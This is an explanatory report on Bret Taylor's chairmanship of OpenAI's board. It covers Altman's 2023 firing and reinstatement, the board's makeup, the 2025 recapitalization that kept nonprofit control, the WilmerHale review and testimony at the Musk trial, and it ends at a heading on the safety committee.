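# Bret Taylor on OpenAI's governance, nonprofit control and restructuring

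## Who is Bret Taylor, and how did he come to chair OpenAI's board?

Bret Taylor (born 1980) is an American programmer and entrepreneur who has chaired the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since November 2023, the month when the previous directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Unusually for a company of OpenAI's size, a nonprofit controls the business that builds and sells its AI models, and Taylor chairs the boards of both. Throughout his time as chair, people have publicly disputed whether the nonprofit really directs that business and whether its directors can hold Altman to account.

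### Career before OpenAI

Taylor grew up near San Francisco, earned two computer science degrees at Stanford and joined Google in 2003, where he led the team that co-created Google Maps. He left in 2007 and founded FriendFeed, a social network, with several former Google employees. Facebook bought it in 2009 for an estimated $50 million, adopted its "like" button, and made Taylor chief technology officer the next year. In 2012 he left to found Quip, which made a competitor to Google Docs. Salesforce, a large seller of business software, bought Quip in 2016, and Taylor rose to co-chief executive alongside co-founder Marc Benioff before leaving in January 2023. A month later he and Clay Bavor, another former Google executive, founded Sierra, which sells businesses AI agents, software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

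He also sat on Twitter's board from 2016 and chaired it from 2021, including when Elon Musk bought the company. *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama* (Meyer, 2025) recounts the takeover. In April 2022 Musk agreed to become a director, changed his mind within days and offered $44 billion for the whole company. Twitter accepted, Musk tried to pull out, and the board sued to enforce the deal. Taylor, rather than chief executive Parag Agrawal, dealt with Musk during the court fight and spoke publicly for the company. Musk eventually agreed to go ahead, and the sale closed that October. Rick Smith, who runs the Taser maker Axon and had Taylor on his board, described him at the time as the director who would ask everyone to pause and "take the emotion out of this."

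Taylor had already led a board through a very public crisis when he came to OpenAI. He also had a history with Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later sued the organization and bid for its assets.

### The structure Taylor inherited

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI also states there that it owes its "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders.

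Donations did not cover the cost of the computers the founders wanted, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Under this "capped profit" structure, investors could earn returns up to a limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the mission came ahead of returns for investors, that the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and that all investors and employees signed agreements about the company's obligations.

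Nonprofit control here means the nonprofit's legal power over the for-profit. Until 2025 the nonprofit's directors governed everything OpenAI did. Since then they have exercised control chiefly by appointing and removing the for-profit's directors. Control is different from share ownership, because the size of a stake does not by itself determine who controls a company.

Microsoft was the investor with the most at stake. It put in $13 billion over three rounds, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to testimony in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, reported by Piedmont Exedra. In return it received a share of the profits and an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still sell the technology itself. The first agreements gave Microsoft no rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. Microsoft had no seat on the board. Most of the directors were independent, and those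 directors held no equity in OpenAI.

Twitter's directors answered to shareholders, who stood to benefit directly from a suit to make Musk pay the agreed price. But at OpenAI, as the corporate governance scholar Charles Elson told Meyer in 2025, Taylor had "no shareholders that will pressure" him one way or the other. Instead, he had a mission to interpret, which arguably gives a board more freedom and leaves outsiders with fewer fixed standards for judging it.

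### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which hindered the directors' work. The board had six members, including Altman and its chairman, Brockman. The other four all voted to remove Altman: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board also removed Brockman as chairman in the same announcement, and he chose to leave with Altman.

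The directors had told Microsoft nothing beforehand. They had no duty to, and Microsoft had no vote it could use against them. Fortune (2023) noted three days later that investors in a more traditional company could have removed such a board, but OpenAI's could not. But more than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned, and Microsoft announced that it would hire all the employees. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later told the court that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

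Within five days the board voted to bring Altman back, with Sutskever among those in favor. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the vote "a Hail Mary." He still defended the original decision but criticized how his colleagues had carried it out. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he said they had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice.

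None of this changed the nonprofit's legal control, and no investor or court overruled the directors. But legal control over a research company is of little use if nearly all its researchers can leave for its largest investor in the same week. The staff and Microsoft had made it plain that this could happen, and any later board, including Taylor's, would know it.

*Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported the settlement in the early hours of November 22, New York time. Altman would return as chief executive but would not have a seat on the board. The new board would have three members: Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo would keep his seat.

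### Who chose the new directors

For more than two years, the public knew little about how those three names had emerged. Some of the details came out in May 2026 at the trial in Oakland, California, where Microsoft was a defendant alongside OpenAI. The evidence included a text thread from November 21, 2023, between Altman, Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court had earlier released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the version with most of the names restored.

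Altman, who had been dismissed and was negotiating his return, was asking Microsoft, his largest investor, whom it wanted on the board. When Diane Greene, the former Google Cloud chief, was named, Scott replied with the words quoted in GeekWire's title. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to Greene and the games executive Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. WIRED reported that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, and that one of the 14 later joined the board.

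By the evening, Altman was proposing the board that OpenAI ended up with: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive only. GeekWire reports no objection to Taylor, but Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman partly agreed, but wrote that he would accept the arrangement. "it's bullshit but i want to save this," he wrote, and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella then asked if he could call Summers that night.

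Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof of how far Microsoft influenced a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the conversation, that Microsoft had only made suggestions, and that the board was free to ignore them. The messages partly support both accounts. Microsoft did not get its way on Summers, and Altman's wording suggests reluctant acceptance, which fits a compromise with the outgoing directors better than a free choice of friendly overseers. But neither of the candidates Nadella opposed ever joined the board, and one of the two he suggested, Desmond-Hellmann, did. Whatever the outgoing directors contributed, Altman was discussing with his main investor who should supervise him next, soon after those directors had fired him for a lack of candor. Two of the three people on Altman's list, Taylor and Summers, then formed the committee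 that oversaw the law firm WilmerHale's review of the firing.

In court, Musk's attorney asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up." Taylor was an obvious candidate by that standard.

Taylor has described his motive differently. In February 2024 he told Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, that he had accepted because he cared about OpenAI's mission and had been "pretty anxious over the course of that weekend that the mission was at risk." He was already well into setting up Sierra at the time. The two accounts are compatible, since others could want him for his steadiness while he took the job for the mission. But Taylor saw the danger to the mission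 in that weekend's upheaval, whereas the directors who fired Altman had seen it in Altman's conduct.

### From three directors to eleven

At the end of November 2023, Altman and Taylor set out their plans in two letters to staff, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. They said the three directors would enlarge the board, improve OpenAI's governance and arrange an independent review of the firing. Taylor promised directors whose experience would cover the mission "from technology to safety to policy." Both men said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

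In the letter, which he posted on X, Taylor (2023) listed the board's tasks as stabilizing the company, building out a qualified and diverse board, and strengthening its procedures. He wrote that he already had "a full plate of commitments" and added, "when these transitional tasks have been completed, I intend to step away," leaving other directors to oversee OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) took this to mean that he did not plan to remain on the board long term.

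The board did grow. Desmond-Hellmann joined in March 2024, and Altman regained his own seat the same year. By the time of the trial in May 2026 there were four further directors:

- Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, chairman of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners
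- Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Corporation of America

Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That left eight directors, and of the original three, only Taylor and D'Angelo remained.

OpenAI's next two board appointees, named in July 2026, were David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chairman and chief executive of the American custody bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the choice as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly as soon as 2027. In a statement, Taylor cited the pair's record of using technology to reshape financial services and said they would be valuable as OpenAI serves more businesses and people. In September, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined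 the nonprofit's board, which he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

Of the eleven directors now on the nonprofit's board, three come from finance or infrastructure investment (Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince) and three run or have run technology companies (Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman). Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers. Desmond-Hellmann has leadership experience at a large foundation, Seligman at a media and electronics business, and Nakasone in the military. Judged against Taylor's 2023 promise, the board covers technology well. Safety expertise took longer to add. None of the first three directors came from that field, and Christiano joined almost three years after the promise. Policy looks like the weakest area. Summers had the clearest background in it, and neither of the bankers who joined after he left has made a career in government.

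Taylor is still on the board. In July 2026, when Vélez and Vince joined, he chaired the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit's name since October 2025) and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company it controls. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists him as the Foundation's chair in a version that also lists Christiano, and so dates from September 2026 or later.

In his 2023 post, Taylor pleaded a full plate, and Axios took the post as notice of a short stay. But he set no deadline, and governance can always be improved. OpenAI completely reorganized itself in 2025 and was still adding directors the following autumn, so on a generous reading the transition had not ended. Taylor's tone had changed early. By February 2024, when the board still had three members, he was calling the role "one of the privileges of my career." He was also telling Robison that he would recuse himself wherever OpenAI's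 business might overlap with Sierra's, which suggests he expected to stay for a while.

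## Why did Taylor's board plan to end nonprofit control, and what did it keep?

In December 2024, after Taylor spoke at an Axios conference, the Axios article *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* reported that investors in the latest funding round could demand their money back if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure within two years. "Our fiduciary duty is to the mission, not to shareholders," Taylor told the audience. But he believed that reaching AGI would continue to require billions of dollars, and the capped-profit structure was making that money harder to raise.

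### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI (2024) published the board's plan on December 27 as *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. In 2019, OpenAI had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024, major companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." The board therefore planned to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive some of the shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

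OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the nonprofit easily "do more than control the for-profit." Under the plan, the nonprofit would have had a great deal of money but no control over the for-profit.

Taylor told the Axios audience that the change could leave the nonprofit "more sustainable, extremely well financed." He agreed that the board's task in some ways resembled that of a company board selling a business, calling the comparison "directionally the right way to think about it." Axios pointed out that Altman would be on both sides of the negotiation, since he sat on the nonprofit's board and would presumably run the newly independent company. Taylor also acknowledged that a board can talk to shareholders, while a mission "is something that can be interpreted."

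### Why critics said no price would be fair

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI had not explained who would hold the votes in the new company. Brundage also worried that a separate, well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company."

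The fullest legal case against ending nonprofit control came from Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organizers include Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. In April 2025 it sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit under charity law. The campaign argued that control over how AGI is developed and governed was so central to the nonprofit's purpose that giving it up would violate that purpose.

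The argument depends on the charity's purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make sure that one particular technology benefits humanity, and its most direct means of doing so is to control the company building it. A charity that feeds the hungry can sell its warehouse at a fair price and feed more people with the proceeds, but an endowment for hospitals and schools, however large, would not let OpenAI's nonprofit hold back a dangerous system. The attorneys general would also have lost influence. They supervise charities, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explained that they could no longer have used charity law to oversee the business once the charity stopped controlling it.

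The board mainly argued that a nonprofit controlling a company too poor to build AGI would have little say over how AGI turned out. That is a serious point, but it supports issuing ordinary shares better than it supports ending nonprofit control. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered a separate petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. It told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. The response is dated May 15, 2025, ten days after the board dropped the most disputed part of the plan.

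### Musk's bid and lawsuit

Before that happened, Musk tried to buy the assets. He and several for-profit investors made their proposal on February 10, 2025, according to The Mendocino Voice. They offered $97.4 billion. Press reports the month before had put the stake under discussion for the nonprofit at about $30 billion, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one was for outright control and the other for a shareholding. The board rejected the bid.

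Taylor later testified that the offer had surprised him. Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and a purchase of the nonprofit by for-profit investors "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit," he said, as quoted by Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. The bid was inconsistent with the lawsuit, but it was also awkward for the board, which had been preparing to exchange control for a fair price. The bid may also have affected the eventual terms. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly as a defense against a hostile takeover. The nonprofit received such rights eight months later.

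In his suit, Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought about $150 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status. On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide whether the allegations were true, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No ruling from that court had been reported as of early December 2026.

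The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had honored its charitable purpose. It also produced little evidence about the restructuring. Courthouse News reported that the judge barred most questions to Taylor about the role of the attorneys general and limited questions about the 2025 changes in general, because the changes came after Musk had sued.

### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a note at the top of the announcement, Taylor wrote that the board decided this after "hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, later described a more active role for herself and Bonta. She said in a statement, reprinted in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, that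 OpenAI had first proposed to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business, and had changed course after their "engagement and prompting."

Both versions give the officials a part in the decision to keep nonprofit control, and the board seems unlikely to have made it without them. Four months earlier, the board had presented the end of that control as good for the mission, and OpenAI still needed capital. In his letter to staff, published with Taylor's note, Altman now put the need at hundreds of billions of dollars and eventually perhaps trillions. Keeping nonprofit control did not deter investors. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, with the nonprofit still appointing its directors.

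The board kept the rest of the financial plan. The for-profit would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder. Altman also confirmed that the profit caps would be removed. He wrote that they had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." In September, Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's holding would likely be worth more than $100 billion.

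### The terms of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, which exchanged capped-profit interests for ordinary shares, and the nonprofit took its current name, the OpenAI Foundation.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) provides that the Foundation keeps control "so long as" it holds these shares, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

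The Foundation does not have exclusive power to dismiss directors, however. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. For now, that would be difficult without the Foundation's support. At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each ordinary share carries one vote, a two-thirds majority without the Foundation would need about nine-tenths of the other votes, so Microsoft could block it alone.

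OpenAI valued the 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies the whole company is worth $500 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The payout grows with the price. OpenAI has called the potential addition "significant" but has not disclosed its size. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed where caution would serve the public better.

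The Foundation's percentage stake can fall because each sale of new shares to investors dilutes it. In a compliance review that September, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the stake at close to $200 billion. At the $852 billion valuation, 26% would be worth about $222 billion, so the stake may have fallen to around 23%. That estimate relies on rounded figures, and in July Aguilar and Bracy (2026) still gave the stake as 26% in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

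Aguilar and Bracy, whose coalition of more than 50 organizations campaigned against the restructuring, also dispute the price. They say no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up, and that a court or regulator could still require a larger stake. OpenAI says the board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Both statements can be true, because the advisers could have counseled the board without publicly certifying the price.

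Microsoft's license also no longer excludes AGI, so the nonprofit has lost its freedom to decide that nobody should sell such technology. Altman testified that Microsoft still gets nothing if OpenAI itself withholds a technology, for example for safety reasons. OpenAI can therefore still hold a technology back, but OpenAI Group would normally make that decision, and the Foundation could intervene on safety grounds.

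### A worked example of the money

How good a deal the nonprofit got depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. The following is simplified because not all of the real caps were public, and it ignores the warrant, later dilution and any small direct stake the nonprofit held before 2025.

Suppose the old caps limited investors' total returns to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would receive nothing until investors had collected that sum, and everything after it. With 26% of the shares, the nonprofit instead receives 26% of the value from the first dollar. If the total value is V trillion dollars, the nonprofit would get V − 1 trillion under the old terms once V passes 1, and 0.26V trillion under the new terms. These amounts are equal when 0.74V = 1, which is a total value of about $1.35 trillion.

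| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the old cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | about $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

A higher cap would raise the break-even point proportionally. The warrant would not help much in the middle of the table, because a tenfold rise from the October 2025 price implies a company worth roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same.

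If the real caps were anywhere near this high, Taylor could fairly say that the nonprofit is richer today than it would have been under the old terms. But the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have gained if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, which is the case OpenAI had adopted the caps for.

### What the nonprofit has paid out

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI appointed a nonprofit commission to advise on how the nonprofit should use its resources for charitable work. Altman said the commission would consider how the nonprofit could support "a more democratic AI future" and have an effect in health, education, public services and science. Meanwhile, the board negotiated control with the attorneys general.

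OpenAI set up the $50 million People-First AI Fund on the commission's recommendation, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities*. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied. In December 2025 the fund awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups across the United States, an average of about $195,000 each, and let them decide how to spend it. The remaining $9.5 million went to health care and local journalism projects, including Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get medical bills forgiven. The Foundation then committed another $50 million for 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and has since named that year's grantees.

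These sums are tiny compared with the Foundation's $130 billion stake. The first $50 million was less than 0.05% of it. When the recapitalization closed, Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience," meaning technical protection against AI's risks, but gave no timetable. In 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain noted that this is under 1% of the stake, while a private foundation would have to distribute 5% a year. The comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation's wealth consists of shares in an unlisted company, which it cannot easily sell.

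### Does the nonprofit "remain in control"?

On the day the recapitalization closed, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*, "The nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit." The nonprofit does appoint the for-profit's directors, but its control is narrower than "remains" suggests. OpenAI Group's own directors now manage the business, and on most questions they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. On safety and security decisions, however, they may consider only the mission, and the Foundation has a right of approval.

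The two boards also have nearly the same members. Taylor testified in May 2026 that all eight of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the for-profit's board. Kolter stayed off it because he chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. In September Christiano became the second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which met a condition the attorneys general had set for October. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he attends the for-profit's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

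That leaves nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. If Kolter and Christiano concluded that a director of OpenAI Group was neglecting the mission, they would need four more votes to remove the director by simple majority, all from people who serve alongside that director. If the whole board of OpenAI Group neglected the mission, nine of the eleven people responsible for replacing it would be voting on themselves. Not For Private Gain concluded that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless."

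OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance." This argument has some merit, because directors who attend OpenAI Group's meetings know far more about it than a separate board relying on management's reports would. The attorneys general accepted the arrangement but required annual training for the shared directors on their two sets of duties. The training can remind these directors which duty applies at a given moment, but it does not give a vote to anyone else.

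Taylor's description of the nonprofit at the trial does little to support his case. Asked whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety," and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." Because the question was about researchers, he was not denying that the nonprofit governs. Still, as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no public sign of Foundation employees working on oversight of the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Its control consisted of legal rights held by part-time directors, most of whom also governed the company.

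### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, since public investors would buy ordinary shares, not Class N shares. It would also let the Foundation sell shares on a public market to fund its grants. But any new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage stake, and with it the Foundation's ability to resist a two-thirds vote to remove directors. The board would also gain many identifiable owners who can say what they want, which Taylor had told Axios a mission lacks.

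Aguilar and Bracy see risks for investors, who would be buying shares in a company whose controlling charity must by law put its mission above the share price. Their coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses those risks. They also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

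Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. The agreements already offer some protection, since OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, create other shares that can elect directors, or change its charter to the Foundation's disadvantage. The Foundation must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any reduction in its Class N rights. So a listing could weaken those rights only if the Foundation's board consented, and nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company that would be selling the shares.

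## How has Taylor's board overseen Sam Altman and the safety of OpenAI's models?

Taylor's board began its oversight of Altman by examining why the previous directors had fired him. On December 8, 2023, Taylor announced in a note added to his and Altman's letters to staff that he and Summers, as the board's special committee, had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale.

### The WilmerHale review

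Over three months, WilmerHale's lawyers collected more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses, including former directors and OpenAI executives. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to his firing. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion," but that they had moved fast, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security," or about how fast OpenAI was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

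On the committee's recommendation, the board kept Altman as chief executive and gave him back his seat as a director. Taylor said the directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." They also tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the directors, which is the most important point. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement of November 17, in which they said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, accurately described their reasons. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" does not show that they were wrong, since a board may have good grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

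The public cannot check the summary against the full findings. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI did not publish. According to later press reports, WilmerHale never wrote one, which would fit OpenAI's announcement, since it mentions only briefings to the special committee. If the findings were oral, Taylor is the only current director who received those briefings as a committee member, because Summers has left. The review did not end the argument about Altman. In April 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discussed a 16,000-word New Yorker article with "Can He Be Trusted?" in its title.

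### Toner and McCauley's case, and Taylor's reply

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had fired Altman, wrote in The Economist that OpenAI's experience showed why AI companies could not be left to govern themselves. Toner then said on a podcast, the TED AI Show, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety. She said the incidents formed a pattern that could not be explained away, even if any one of them could.

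Taylor sent the podcast a statement that relied on WilmerHale's findings and did not dispute her specific allegations. He and Summers then replied at more length in The Economist. They wrote that they did not accept the two women's claims and that both women had given "ample input" to the review. They added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues."

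Taylor and Summers claimed more in their reply than the published findings support. WilmerHale had found that the directors did not fire Altman over safety concerns. Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement," which is a judgment about whether such a concern would have justified the firing. They also quoted the finding about investors, customers and business partners, but that finding does not cover Toner's charge that Altman had misled the board.

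Toner and WilmerHale largely agreed on the motive. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner had written that year that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", not a desire to slow its work. But supervision and safety are hard to separate at a company like OpenAI, because directors who receive wrong information about safety procedures cannot tell whether a product is safe to release.

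Taylor and Summers did answer one allegation in substance, Toner's claim that nobody told the board about the launch of ChatGPT. They pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This helps explain why management might not have thought the launch worth a board discussion, but it does not contradict Toner's claim.

Their praise of Altman's openness is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers his dealings with the new board and reveals little about how he had treated the old one. For about half of that time, WilmerHale was also reviewing his firing. But Taylor and Summers had heard evidence that the public had not, and Toner and McCauley had published no documents to prove their claims. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accepted parts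 of the reply but questioned whether it was written in good faith. Taylor may simply have wanted the dispute to end; he and Summers regretted that Toner kept returning to the subject "rather than moving forward."

### What witnesses said under oath

The subject came up again two years later at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In recorded testimony, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She listed lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She believed Altman's behavior had spread to others, Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. Toner also testified that she had little trust in Altman.

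McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that the allegation was true, which the jury never had to decide.

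Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, was in some ways a more useful witness because her testimony helped both sides. She described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with it. This supports Toner's account, although Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

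Musk's lawyer told Altman in court that Sutskever, his co-founder, had warned the board of "a pattern of lying" in November 2023, KTVU reported. Altman disputed the lawyer's characterizations. Sutskever had stood by Altman's firing in his own testimony, although he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and so had a lot to lose if the company was damaged.

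Each of these witnesses had some reason to favor one side. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati now runs a rival startup. But people with different interests described similar behavior, which makes it harder to treat the 2023 dispute as a personal falling-out. Murati's evidence also supports Taylor's practical conclusion, since she distrusted Altman but still thought removing him put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart."

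Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings." Asked about the board's statement that he was not consistently candid, he said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," the Daily Journal reported. His doubts conflict with the WilmerHale review that Taylor's board relied on to keep him, which found that the statement gave the directors' real reasons.

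Taylor testified on May 11 and 12. Published accounts of his testimony cover Musk's bid and the nonprofit's role, but no report has surfaced of him testifying about Altman's candor, so his Economist reply remains his fullest known statement on it.

### Altman's outside investments

The trial also produced evidence about Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the restructuring, puts these stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies. They include about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI. Around the end of 2025, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares.

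An outside investment is not misconduct, and a board can manage the conflict it creates if the people concerned disclose it and stay out of the decision. For Cerebras, that would have left six of the eight directors to decide. It is not clear from the public evidence whether the board followed this process. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

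### How the Safety and Security Committee developed

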